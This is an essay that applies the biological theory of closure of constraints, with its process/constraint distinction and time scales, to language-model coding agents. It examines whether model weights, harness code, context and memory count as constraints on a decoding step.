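# Telling processes from constraints in software agent systems

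## What is the difference between a process and a constraint, and what is a language-model agent made of?

Closure of constraints is a theory in theoretical biology about how living systems maintain themselves. Matter and energy constantly flow through an organism, and its parts wear out and need replacing. According to the theory, the organism lasts because that flow also produces the structures that channel it, such as enzymes and blood vessels. We can use the theory to ask whether a software agent maintains itself in anything like the same sense. A software agent here means a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on the output.

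The question comes up because agents contain many loops. A coding assistant runs a command, the result goes into the model's next input, and the model's next output triggers another command. Notes from one session come back at the start of the next. But most loops don't maintain anything. In a thermostat, the room's temperature switches the heater, the heater changes the temperature, and neither helps produce the thermostat. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback loops, recursive algorithms and biochemical cycles among the things that writers often confuse with the closed organisation of living beings. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that a language model is not the product of its own activity and that its activity does not even directly affect it. That conclusion is about the model alone, whereas an agent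 also includes files and notes, which the model's output does change.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish processes from constraints to explain what separates closure in living things from every other causal cycle. Anyone applying their theory to an agent has to sort the agent's parts into these two kinds first.

### Process and constraint

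A process is a change that transforms, consumes or produces something. A constraint alters how a process goes, while the constraint's relevant features stay unchanged at that process's time scale.

The standard illustration is a ball rolling down an inclined plane. The process is the ball's movement from the top to the bottom, and the constraint is the plane. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) write in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* that the plane confines the ball's motion to two dimensions. The plane therefore affects where the ball goes, while gravity pulls it down. When the ball reaches the bottom, the plane has the same slope as before, and the next ball will roll the same way.

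The plane guides the ball, but the rolling does nothing to make or maintain the plane. Somebody built the plane, and it would still stand if no ball ever touched it. In organisms, however, the guided processes help make the constraints that guide them.

A thing is a constraint only relative to some process. A wooden inclined plane is a product when a carpenter saws and nails its boards together, and it is material when fifty years of rain rot it. Montévil and Mossio accordingly hold that nothing is a constraint in itself, and their two-part formal test identifies constraints relative to one process and one time scale.

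### Where the idea comes from

When physicists and chemists describe a system, they usually put the constraints in from outside, as boundary conditions, parameters or limits on the configurations that the system can take. Montévil and Mossio draw here on two papers from 1972 and 1973 by Howard Pattee, a physicist who turned to theoretical biology. Constraints of this sort do not owe their existence to the dynamics they act on. The inclined plane is one of them. (Pattee's own interest lay in organisms, and Pattee (2001), in *The Physics of Symbols*, made constraints a necessary condition for genetic symbols to control physical construction.)

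The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen approached the question through Aristotle's kinds of cause. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that when a mapping f: A → B takes a set A to a set B, B has two causes. A is the material cause, which is turned into B, and f is the efficient cause, which does the turning. For a loaf of bread, the flour would be a material cause and the oven an efficient one. Rosen held that all organisms, and no other material systems, are closed to efficient causation. A system closed in this way produces every efficient cause at work inside it, though its materials may come from outside. Montévil and Mossio accept the core of this but object that it is too abstract to use, because it gives a biologist little help in deciding which entities in a cell are the efficient causes.

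Stuart Kauffman, another theoretical biologist, started from the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as a constrained release of energy. Gas expanding in a cylinder does work by pushing a piston, but the same gas does no work when it expands into empty space. In the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, the cylinder and piston are there from the start. Kauffman argued that a self-maintaining system has to use its work to build the constraints that make further work possible, which he called a work–constraint cycle.

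Montévil and Mossio combine Rosen's and Kauffman's accounts. As in Rosen, closure holds among the makers, while materials can enter and leave. As in Kauffman, the makers are constraints on a flow of matter and energy. Montévil and Mossio add a way to identify the constraints, by looking at what stays the same over the time a process needs. A set of constraints has closure of constraints when each one depends on another in the set and helps produce another in the set. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and is unchanged by it, and the cell makes its enzymes with ribosomes, which are also unchanged by the process.

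A system can be closed in this sense and still depend heavily on its surroundings. Every organism needs a supply of energy, and Montévil and Mossio allow that external constraints also act on a closed system. An agent's need for electricity and a data centre would therefore not by itself rule out closure.

### Why the water cycle does not qualify

Seawater evaporates, the vapour condenses into clouds, the clouds release rain, the rain feeds rivers, and the rivers run back to the sea. This cycle can continue for as long as the sun shines, but each item in it is the material for the next, so a cloud is gone once it has turned into rain. In Rosen's vocabulary, the cycle has only material causes. Montévil and Mossio point out that clouds, rain and rivers do not act as constraints on each other, and that outside conditions such as the ground and the sun are enough to describe the whole cycle.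 A river does cut the bed that then guides it, but the bed does not make whatever produces the rain.

Some physical systems come closer to an organism's self-maintenance than the water cycle does. When a layer of liquid is heated from below past a certain threshold, its molecules stop moving at random and form Bénard cells, in which billions of them turn together along hexagonal paths. The pattern draws nearby molecules into its motion, which helps maintain the flow that sustains it. Mossio and colleagues call this a minimal form of self-maintenance. A single structure helps maintain itself, whereas an organism has many constraints that maintain one another.

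An agent's loop could resemble any of these cases. Text becomes a command, the command produces a result, and the result becomes more text, which at first looks much like rain and rivers. A circular diagram of these steps is not enough to tell which case the loop resembles, because it does not show which items the loop uses up and which ones outlast it.

### The parts of a coding assistant

Codex CLI is a coding assistant from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe an example in which a user asks it to fix a type error in main.py. Codex sends the request to the model with its standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's first output contains a request to print the file, so Codex does so and adds the file's contents to the text. The second output locates the fault on line 42 and includes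 a patch, which Codex applies. The third contains a request to run the project's tests, which print so much that Codex has to shorten the accumulated text before it can continue. In general, the cycle stops when an output contains no tool requests. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, most popular agents share this design.

The *weights* are the learned numbers of the model, normally fixed while it is in use. Training sets them, usually by pre-training on a large body of text and then by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *checkpoint* is one saved version of the weights. Changing the weights takes access to them and the means to train, which for a commercial model means the company that provides it. Users can only choose among models. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival coding assistant, explains how to switch models in the middle of a session, but a switch of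 that kind exchanges one set of weights for another and alters neither. (The guide also uses the word "checkpoint" for a snapshot of the user's files, which has nothing to do with weights.)

A *decoding step* is the computation that adds one token (a word or piece of a word) to the text. An *inference run* is the series of decoding steps that produces one output. Tirmazi and colleagues put the speed of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, at about 65 tokens per second, or roughly 15 milliseconds per step. At that rate, an output of 100,000 tokens takes about 26 minutes. One user request can start a long series of runs, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control. In Claude Code, the user can stop the agent at any moment with a keystroke and type a correction.

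The *context window* is the text that the model can read at a given step, including the prompt and the model's own earlier output. Engineers also use the term for the maximum size of this text, which is 1,000,000 tokens for Fable 5. Codex assembles the text from the user's messages, tool results and the model's output, mostly by adding to the end. Bolin explains that within a turn, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Even when the user changes the working directory mid-conversation, Codex appends a message about the change where it can and leaves the earlier text alone.

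Codex does this to save computation. For every token in the text, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it needs again for each later token. The *KV cache* stores them so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. A provider can reuse them from one run to the next if the new prompt starts with exactly the same text, and the computation needed for sampling then grows linearly over a conversation instead of quadratically. Only the provider's software fills and discards the cache. It typically discards it after five to ten idle minutes and within an hour at most, according to the blog guide *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), though for some models the cache can last up to a day. If a user switches models or changes the list of tools, the next run can't use the stored results.

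The *system prompt* consists of standing instructions at the start of the context window. In Codex it runs to several hundred lines, and the agent puts it at the start of every run in a session. Bolin reports that OpenAI's server controls the content of one system message, while the program on the user's machine supplies the instructions and the tool definitions. Those instructions come from a file that the user can name in the settings, or from text that OpenAI bundles with Codex. Other assistants build the prompt from modules when they start. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists identity, tool guidance, behavioural rules and memory from earlier sessions among these modules, so material from past work can end up in the standing instructions.

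The *harness* is the ordinary program code that calls the model, runs its tools and assembles its context. Codex CLI is a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses, uses the word more broadly, for everything in an agent except the model. That definition includes prompts and memory, so the narrower one is better suited to telling the parts apart. Harnesses vary greatly in size. The smallest in the comparison has about 100 lines and a single tool, while the whole study covered roughly four million lines. Developers change a harness by releasing a new version, and users change its behaviour through settings and plug-ins. A program can also change a harness. The paper cites work by Lin and colleagues on a system that automatically revises an agent's tools, memory and other components using feedback on its runs.

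The *memory store* consists of files or databases outside the model that an agent reads and writes across runs. Anthropic documents two kinds for Claude Code. Users write instruction files named CLAUDE.md, and the model writes notes, mainly about the user's preferences, corrections and ongoing work, in a separate folder for each project. Users can also edit or delete the model's notes, or ask the model to add a line to CLAUDE.md. When a session starts, the harness loads the main CLAUDE.md and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to the notes, whichever comes first. The model opens the detailed notes later if it needs them. Notes stay on disk until the user or the model changes them, which the model may do during a session.

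*Compaction* replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to start it, but now the harness starts it automatically once the text passes a set length. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Rombaut's study of thirteen open-source coding agents, found only one, Cline, in which the model decides to compact. But Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all prompt a model to write the summary, and Claude Code users can add instructions about what to keep.

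The agent usually keeps the full transcript in storage but no longer works from it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Fable 5, a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would need a new one for every query. So each compaction starts from the result of the last one, and whatever an earlier summary left out stays out. In the job with main.py, that could be the details of the failed tests, the decision about line 42 or even the user's original request. Claude Code's harness protects one item from this loss by rereading the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after a compaction. An instruction in that file comes back word for word, while one that the user only typed into the conversation may be gone.

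## How does the theory decide that something is a constraint?

Sorting the parts of a coding assistant takes a more exact test than the picture of a ball on an inclined plane. Montévil and Mossio give one in the first of their paper's four definitions. They write a process as A → B, meaning that A becomes B. A thing C is a constraint on that process, at a time scale τ, if and only if it meets two conditions:

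1. At τ, the process under C's influence differs from the process without it, as far as B is concerned.
2. At τ, all the features of C that play a role in this difference are the same after the process as before it.

*Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025) presents an older wording of the definition and calls the two conditions *causal power* and *conservation*. Montévil and Mossio phrase both in terms of symmetry, by which they mean a change that doesn't affect the relevant aspects of an object. Conservation is a symmetry in time because C's relevant features stay the same throughout the process. Causal power is a lack of symmetry because removing C's influence changes the result.

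The difference has to show up in B. If someone puts a stone beside an inclined plane, the scene changes, but the ball reaches the bottom exactly as before, so the stone has no causal power over the rolling. Something that only makes one result more likely than another can qualify, but the difference it makes can't be negligible. Montévil and Mossio hold that a single epithelial cell contributes too little to the regulation of insulin levels to be a constraint on it, and that only a group of cells counts as one.

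Likewise, only the features that matter to the process have to be conserved. The inclined plane can fade in the sun and still count as a constraint, as long as its slope and surface stay the same while the ball rolls.

### Blood vessels and enzymes

Blood vessels have causal power over the transport of oxygen from the lungs to the body's cells, because they bring it close to every cell, and without them it could only diffuse. They do this through their spatial structure, a branching network of tubes. To check whether this structure is conserved, we need a value for τ, and Montévil and Mossio suggest the average time that blood takes for one trip round the body. According to El-Hani and colleagues, the 5.6 litres of blood in a human body go round three times a minute, so τ is about 20 seconds. The layout of the vessels doesn't change in that time. It does change over longer periods, for example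 when new vessels grow, but that doesn't affect its role in carrying oxygen during any one trip.

We can describe a vessel as a smooth tube or as many cells arranged in a tube, and the shape persists under both descriptions. Montévil and Mossio therefore leave the level of description out of their definition. They also leave out spatial scale because, at least as a first approximation, any region large enough to contain the vessels gives the same result. Changing the time scale τ, however, can change whether something counts as a constraint.

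Enzymes are a harder case because they change while they work. An enzyme makes a chemical reaction go much faster, so it clearly has causal power. To do this, it binds to the molecule it acts on and may gain or lose electrons or protons. By the time the reaction is complete, the enzyme has released the molecule and returned to its initial configuration. Conservation requires only that the enzyme be the same at the end of the process as at the start, so it allows these temporary changes.

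Over longer periods the enzyme decays and the cell has to replace it. So the enzyme changes at time scales both shorter and longer than τ, and it counts as a constraint because it is unchanged at τ itself. Montévil and Mossio insist that causal power and conservation must hold at the same time scale. An enzyme that was stable for only a microsecond would not count as a constraint on a reaction that took a second.

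### What the time scale measures

In this theory, a time scale is a characteristic time, which expresses how fast a process runs and need not be related to how long the process lasts. It is typically the τ in an exponential decay, exp(−t/τ). If a disturbed system returns to equilibrium in this way, about 37 per cent of the disturbance remains after a time τ, and about 5 per cent after 3τ.

Montévil and Mossio use lactase, an enzyme that digests lactose, to explain the difference between the time scale τ and the total duration of a process. A bacterium with a steady supply of lactose can go on digesting it for an arbitrarily long time, but τ is only the time the cell needs to digest a given quantity. If τ were the whole period of digestion, almost anything would fail the test given enough time. Lactase, for example, would stop being a constraint as soon as the supply of lactose outlasted the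 enzyme molecules, even though the enzyme worked the same way as before.

The value of τ also depends on which result one has in mind. For delivering oxygen to the whole body, τ is the time the blood takes to make one trip. For moving oxygen from one end of a short piece of vein to the other, τ is the time the blood takes to cover that distance, a small fraction of 20 seconds.

Conservation doesn't have to be perfect. Chemists treat protons as permanent, and Montévil and Mossio point out that this is justified although protons would disintegrate in the very long run. They allow similar approximations for both conditions if they are properly justified, but they set no numerical threshold. Whoever applies the test has to argue that the change in C during one τ is too small to affect what C does.

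Whether a part of an organism counts as a constraint depends on the process under discussion, as it did for the wooden plane. Mossio, Montévil and Longo (2016), in *Theoretical principles for biology*, give the example of crystallins, proteins that make the lens of the eye transparent and act as enzymes in other organs. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* uses the example of an amoeba's outer membrane, which constrains exchanges between the cell and its surroundings but is part of a process if one asks how the amoeba keeps producing and repairing it.

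*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) treats constraints as processes too, since they also change over other time scales, and describes a system only in terms of which processes generate which others. This avoids the problem of a constraint at one time scale becoming a process at another. But the resulting closure of processes also covers candles, tornadoes and the water cycle, as the paper acknowledges, so it no longer distinguishes organisms from non-living systems.

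### When a process seems to take something from its constraint

Conservation implies that a constraint gives no matter or energy to the process it acts on, because the process would then deplete the constraint. The heart appears at first to break this rule, because it seems to give kinetic energy to the blood it pumps.

Montévil and Mossio answer that "the heart" lumps together things that belong in different categories. Before a beat, the heart's muscle cells hold chemical energy. Afterwards, the blood moves faster and the cells have produced chemical waste. The process is therefore the conversion of the cells' chemical energy (A) into the blood's kinetic energy (B). The heart's architecture channels this conversion. It includes the fibres and other structures that turn chemical energy into force, the shape of the organ, and the tissue that conducts the electrical signal. All of these are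 approximately unchanged by the beat. Because one organ contains both the material that a process uses up and the constraints on that process, we have to apply the test to each of its features separately.

ATP, the small molecule that supplies energy to reactions throughout the cell, is another difficult case. A reaction that draws energy from ATP consumes it, which makes ATP a material of that reaction, but the cell keeps making more, so the total amount may hardly change. Under Montévil and Mossio's rule, C fails the test if a process takes something from it, even when another process replaces what was taken. Similarly, a mill wheel driven by water from a tank uses the water even if a tap keeps the tank full.

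A constraint can, however, lose something temporarily and get it back before the process ends. An enzyme qualifies as a constraint in this way, and so can ATP if one considers a longer process. Glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, releases energy, which ATP carries to a reaction elsewhere in the cell. Montévil and Mossio count ATP as a constraint on this transfer because the whole transfer leaves ATP unchanged. Two biologists who mark the start and end of the process at different points can thus disagree about whether ATP is a constraint, even if both apply the definition correctly.

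### Do constraints limit or enable?

Most of the constraints in the examples so far make things happen, although the everyday word suggests something that gets in the way. *Multiscalar Temporality in Human Behaviour* (Loaiza, Trasmundi and Steffensen, 2020) illustrates this with a door. Its hinges prevent nearly every movement that a loose board could make, so a gust of wind makes the door swing around one side. A loose board would be very unlikely to move that way.

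The philosopher Alicia Juarrero argues that the constraints in living systems are generative, meaning that they enable behaviour that would otherwise be impossible. Montévil and Mossio describe most constraints as limiting, because they steer a process towards one of the results that were already possible. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction that could in principle take place without it. The enzyme doesn't appear in the reaction's balance equation, which depends only on the conservation of atoms and electrons.

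They attribute the apparent disagreement to the choice of time scale. Without its enzyme, a reaction might take centuries. Over centuries, the enzyme only favours a reaction that could have happened anyway. Over a period that matters to a cell, almost no reaction would occur without the enzyme, so it is generative. The definition covers both cases because it requires only that B come out differently at τ.

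### How one constraint depends on another

Enzymes decay and vessels need repair, so a lasting system has to keep renewing its constraints. The second definition describes the case in which one constraint contributes to the making of another. Given two time scales, τ₁ and τ₂, C₁ *depends* on C₂ if:

1. C₁ is a constraint at τ₁.
2. At τ₂, C₂ is a constraint on a process that produces features of C₁ which matter to its role at τ₁, and which would not appear without that process.

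Montévil and Mossio then call C₂ *generative* for C₁, a word Juarrero uses differently. An enzyme depends in this way on the ribosomes that make it and on messenger RNA (mRNA), a copy of the relevant gene. The mRNA sets the order in which the ribosomes link amino acids, and the process leaves it unchanged. While the cell is making the enzyme, the enzyme is a product and not yet a constraint.

Dependence between constraints is different from dependence between the steps of a production line, though the two are easy to confuse. A millstone turns grain into flour, and an oven turns the flour into bread. Baking depends on milling because it needs flour, but the millstone did nothing to build the oven. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, one process depends on another while the two constraints are independent. In any system whose steps feed into one another, even a long series of such steps may contain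 no dependence between constraints.

Under the third definition, C₁ depends *directly* on C₂ if C₂ channels the last of the processes at τ₂ that contribute to some relevant feature of C₁. C₁ may therefore depend directly on C₂ for one feature but not for another. In cells with a nucleus, other proteins help a newly made protein mature in a compartment called the endoplasmic reticulum. The shape of the finished enzyme therefore depends directly on those helper proteins and only indirectly on the mRNA, while the number of enzyme molecules depends directly on the mRNA.

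According to Mossio and colleagues, dependence must be direct because the second definition would otherwise cover constraints linked by very long chains of processes, including many cases of no biological interest. Montévil and Mossio apply this requirement to a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Each side needs the other, but cooking comes between the hunt and the meal, so the dependence on the hunters is presumably indirect. The group then falls outside their definition of closure. They admit that this case needs a finer analysis and that their paper gives no theoretical justification for requiring direct dependence. They require it because the parts of an organism seem to control one another more closely than the members of such a group do.

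### The definition of closure

The fourth definition puts these relations together. A set of constraints realises *overall closure* if every constraint in it meets two requirements:

1. It depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
2. At least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly.

A closed set that cannot be split into two closed sets realises *strict closure*, which is what Montévil and Mossio normally mean by "closure". Without this condition, two bacteria on different continents would together count as a single case of closure.

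Their abstract example has five constraints. C₅ helps to produce others but is produced by none of the five, while C₁ is produced with the help of others and produces none of them. Only C₂, C₃ and C₄ both depend on another member of the group and help to produce one, so these three realise closure. They rely on C₅ as an outside condition.

Mossio and colleagues give the example of the small intestine and the blood vessels. The intestine breaks down food and passes nutrients into the blood, and the vessels carry them to every cell. The intestine helps to feed the cells of the vessels, and the vessels help to feed the cells of the intestine, some of which live for only a few days. A full account would have to include the other organs too. Montévil and Mossio reserve the word "closure" for the largest identifiable set of mutually dependent constraints in the system. The heart and the lungs maintain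 each other, but under this definition only the whole set of organs is closed.

For Montévil and Mossio, an observer can't find closure at a single moment, because heartbeats are intermittent and bone repair takes far longer than a nerve impulse. The observer has to consider a period that covers all the relevant time scales, which for an adult mammal range from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of its life, and then extract the network of dependences from it. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) instead defines closure mathematically at each instant. It freezes the operation that acts on a system at one value of the operation's own time, and counts the system as closed if applying the operation leaves the system, and therefore its boundary, unchanged. Closure then holds at every instant, and the system passes through a series of closures over time. This version keeps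 the central idea that a boundary is stable while it channels processes, which in turn regenerate it.

### Why closure needs both slow and fast dependence

C₁'s dependence on C₂ is *slow* if the process that makes C₁ has a longer time scale than the process C₁ channels, and *fast* if it has a shorter one.

Most familiar examples of constraints change slowly. According to *Modeling biological networks* (2021), the bacterium *E. coli* needs minutes to transcribe and translate a gene into a protein. Transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off, take about a second to attach to DNA. Over that second, a protein that takes minutes to make and changes slowly seems constant.

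For fast dependence, Montévil and Mossio cite alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme involved in bone mineralisation. Cells produce it in the same way as other proteins, but mineralisation is slower than this production, so the constraint takes less time to make than the process it channels takes to occur. The production need not be unusually quick, as long as the process is slower.

In fast dependence, the quick process that makes or maintains a constraint might also keep altering it, so Montévil and Mossio require the process to be steady enough that the constraint stays statistically the same over the longer time scale. Individual enzyme molecules can decay and be replaced if the population keeps the features that matter. Replacement doesn't make ATP a constraint under their ruling. The difference is that a reaction that draws on ATP consumes it, whereas mineralisation doesn't use up alkaline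 phosphatase as an ingredient.

Montévil and Mossio state that every closed system must contain both kinds of dependence. One can prove this by following the dependences round a loop. Let τs(C) be the time scale at which a constraint C acts, and τd(C) the time scale of the process that makes it. If C₁ depends on C₂, then C₂ channels the process that makes C₁, so τd(C₁) = τs(C₂).

Now take a loop of three constraints in which C₁ depends on C₂, C₂ on C₃, and C₃ on C₁. The differences between the two time scales of each constraint add up as follows:

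[τs(C₁) − τs(C₂)] + [τs(C₂) − τs(C₃)] + [τs(C₃) − τs(C₁)] = 0

Every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three differences add up to zero whatever the numbers are. None of the differences can be zero, because a constraint would then have to stay unchanged at the same time scale at which it is being made. So at least one difference must be positive and at least one negative. A positive difference means that the constraint acts more slowly than it is made, which is fast dependence, and a negative one means slow dependence.

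Suppose, with invented numbers, that C₁ acts in one second, C₂ in ten minutes and C₃ in two hours:

| Constraint | Acts at (τs) | Made at (τd) | τs − τd | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1 s | 600 s | −599 s | slow |
| C₂ | 600 s | 7,200 s | −6,600 s | slow |
| C₃ | 7,200 s | 1 s | +7,199 s | fast |

C₃ channels the production of C₂ over two hours, and C₂ channels the production of C₁ over ten minutes, so each slower constraint helps produce a faster one. The loop closes only if the one-second process can produce something that stays unchanged for two hours. Otherwise, C₃ must come from outside the set, and the set isn't closed.

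Organisms are more tangled than this. Many constraints in a cell depend on its membrane or its ribosomes, so there is no single loop. The proof still works. Start with any constraint in a finite closed set, go to one on which it depends, and continue in the same way. Sooner or later the path must return to a constraint that it has already passed, which completes a loop, and round that loop the differences again sum to zero. (If a constraint has several roles, its τs here is the time scale of the role it plays in the loop.)

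A chain of dependences can include both kinds and still be open at the ends, so having both kinds doesn't establish closure. The result is more useful for ruling closure out. If slower processes always make the constraints on faster ones, there must be a slowest constraint, and nothing in the set can produce it.

### Are constraints simply the slow things?

Saying that constraints are slow and processes are fast oversimplifies the theory. Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, come close to this when they describe closure. In their summary, every constraint in the set stands between a slower one and a faster one. No finite set can fit that description, because nothing in the set is slower than its slowest member or faster than its fastest.

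The summary fits slow dependence well enough but gives the wrong answer in other cases. A log can lie in a forest for years, but it isn't a constraint on the fire that later burns it, because the fire uses it up. A gardener can tie a young tree to a stake in a minute, and the stake then guides the trunk's growth for two years. The stake is a constraint because it stays in place while the tree grows, however quickly the gardener put it there. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) similarly distinguishes the time scale on which a catalyst acts from the one on which it is produced or repaired.

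Even an activity made up of very brief events can constrain something much slower. Wilson and Prescott show this with Hinton and Nowlan's well-known computer model of evolution. It has a population of 1,000 strings of 20 characters, and a string is fit only if every character is 1. In one version, every character is fixed at 0 or 1. A random string then has about one chance in a million of being right, so there is almost never a fit string for natural selection to favor. In the other version, about half of the characters start as question marks, and each string makes up to 1,000 random guesses at their values during its lifetime. The strings don't pass on their guesses, but those that can reach the right combination, and reach it sooner, leave more descendants. Within about a hundred generations, the zeros have disappeared from the population.

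Wilson and Prescott argue that this guessing, which stands for learning, meets both of Montévil and Mossio's conditions as a constraint on selection. It changes the course of evolution, so it has causal power at the time scale of generations. Like a typical constraint, it can't create a possibility that the population lacks. If the first character were 0 in every string, guessing wouldn't help. The mechanism of guessing is also conserved from one generation to the next, even though each guess is over almost at once and selection alters which characters are open to guessing.

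## Do fixed weights and program code constrain an inference run?

The weights are the first candidate for a constraint, because every output depends on them and ordinary use seems to leave them unchanged. To test whether they are one, we need a specific process, and the simplest is a single decoding step. A is a text of n tokens, B is the same text with one token added, and C is the weights. In the job with main.py, A might end with "the error is on line" and B with "the error is on line 42".

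A step is a natural unit because each step needs the token from the one before. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls token generation inherently sequential. The model processes many tokens at once only during prefill, when it reads the prompt.

Nobody seems to have published a full classification of weights, code and inference runs by Montévil and Mossio's two conditions. The nearest attempt is Vieira and Gabora's *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (2026), which uses a related theory about networks whose parts catalyse the production of further parts. They conclude that AI systems have some organisation of this kind within a task but no closure that persists across contexts. However, they study consciousness rather than the parts of an agent. Calling weights or code a constraint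 is therefore an inference from the definition, and each part needs its own argument.

### The next token as a function of text and weights

Let s be the text so far and θ (theta) the weights. The model computes p(v | s; θ), the probability that the next token is v, for every token v in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write the probability of a whole output y₁ … y_N after a prompt x as a product with one factor per step:

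P(y₁ … y_N | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × p(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N₋₁; θ)

Each factor in the formula has one more token of text than the last, while θ stays the same. The formula therefore assumes that the weights are conserved. We still have to check this assumption against what the machines do, which we will do after discussing causal power.

### What is a decoding step like without the weights?

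The first condition compares the process under C's influence with the process without it. We can picture this comparison for blood vessels, because oxygen would still diffuse without them. But if we delete the weights, the model has nothing to compute with, so no step takes place and there is no process left to compare.

Biology has cases that are nearly as awkward. Without ribosomes a cell makes practically no protein, yet Montévil and Mossio count ribosomes as constraints. We can still compare protein synthesis with and without ribosomes because amino acids can join without them, though extremely slowly and in no useful order. To make the same comparison for a decoding step, we need another way of getting from n tokens to n+1, and there are at least three possibilities.

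If a program chose the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens, the uncertainty would be log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A trained model's choice is usually far less uncertain. Yang and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a *branching factor*, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities. In one of their sharpest contrasts, the branching factor at the start of an output is about 12 (3.6 bits) for a base model, which has had only pre-training, and about 1.2 (0.26 bits) for a version that has also had alignment tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Compared with choosing among equally likely tokens, the base model's uncertainty is roughly 13 bits lower in a single step. Its weights would account for nearly all of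 that drop, and the rest comes from Yang and colleagues cutting off the least likely tokens before measuring.

The second possibility is to keep the model's architecture and fill it with random numbers, so that each step does the same arithmetic in the same time but produces nonsense. This comparison shows that the learned values matter, not just having a very large file. It also shows why a low number of bits is not enough. A network with large random weights can put nearly all the probability on one token, which makes its output very predictable but still useless. The trained weights make the probabilities depend on the text in a particular way, so that "42" becomes likely after a file whose fault is on line 42.

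The third comparison, with another checkpoint, is the only one that users make in practice, when they switch models. Yang and colleagues made this comparison systematically with base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. Depending on the task, the base models usually had two to five times as many effective choices, although the versions did not read exactly the same text because the aligned ones got their prompts in a chat format. Two checkpoints might also both continue "the error is on line" with "42". Swapping them would then make no difference to B, but the weights would still have causal power over that step. Similarly, an inclined plane affects how a ball rolls even though the ball would roll the same way on another plane of the same slope.

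The uniform draw is therefore the best stand-in for the process without C, as diffusion is for the transport of oxygen, and the weights easily meet the first condition when compared with it. Changing the checkpoint is more useful for finding out which features of the weights matter. If rounding every weight to fewer decimal places doesn't change the probabilities, the lost digits were not relevant features, so the second condition doesn't require them to be conserved.

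We can put all three comparisons on one scale. If p is the trained model's distribution and q the substitute, the relative entropy

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

gives the difference between them in bits. When q is uniform, this reduces to log₂ of the vocabulary size minus the uncertainty of p, which is where the 13 bits come from. When q is another checkpoint that gives the same probabilities, D is zero. The size of the weights' effect at a given step is thus always relative to a chosen alternative, although no reasonable choice makes it negligible over a whole output.

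### Do the weights limit the text or make it possible?

The weights are limiting in Montévil and Mossio's sense because they don't add any tokens to the vocabulary, and drawing tokens uniformly at random could produce any text that a model can write.

If the patch for main.py is ten tokens long, however, drawing each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing it. At the 65 tokens per second that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Fable 5, the expected wait would be around 5 × 10⁴¹ years. A model whose branching factor stayed at 1.2 would have only about six effective continuations of that length, since 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. The right patch may not be among them, but if it is, the model will probably produce it within a few attempts.

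The answer depends on the period considered, as it did for enzymes. Given unlimited time, the weights only change the odds of a working patch. But an inference run lasts seconds or minutes, and a working patch appears in that time only because of the weights, so in that sense they are generative.

### Do the weights stay the same?

Ordinary inference reads the weights and doesn't write to them. A recent hardware proposal relies on this. *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) describes how a graphics processor could keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth flash, which offers up to sixteen times the capacity of the memory these processors use now. Flash wears out after 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites, but the system writes the weights only once, when it loads the model, and then only reads them at each decoding step. The KV cache and other data that change with the text stay in the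 ordinary memory.

If each decoding step did rewrite the weights, at 65 tokens per second the flash would reach its limit after somewhere between two and a half and 26 minutes. Saxena and colleagues also found that, in the calculations they studied, the processor requests the weights in the same order at every step, whatever the input. The text affects neither the stored numbers nor the order of reading. (Mixture-of-experts models are different in one respect. They use only some of their weights for each token, and the text determines which. The step still changes none of them.)

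Fixed weights do not change at all during an inference run, whereas an enzyme changes temporarily during a reaction and then recovers. The hardware that stores the weights is a separate matter, as are training systems that load new weights while a model is still generating.

Barandiaran and Almendros consider a language model less autonomous because its activity doesn't directly affect the model. But the second condition requires that a constraint not be directly affected by the process it constrains. Their objection matters over longer periods, because the body's processes wear down and renew its blood vessels, whereas a model's outputs normally do neither to its weights.

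How long the weights stay the same has to be compared with how long the processes they channel take, and the time for one step varies with the model and the hardware. With 64 requests running at once, Saxena and colleagues put the main calculations in one layer at 353 microseconds for Llama-8B and 4,034 microseconds for the much larger Llama-405B. Llama-8B has 32 layers and Llama-405B has 126, so these calculations take about 11 milliseconds per step in the smaller model and half a second in the larger. Fable 5's 15 milliseconds is near the lower end of this range.

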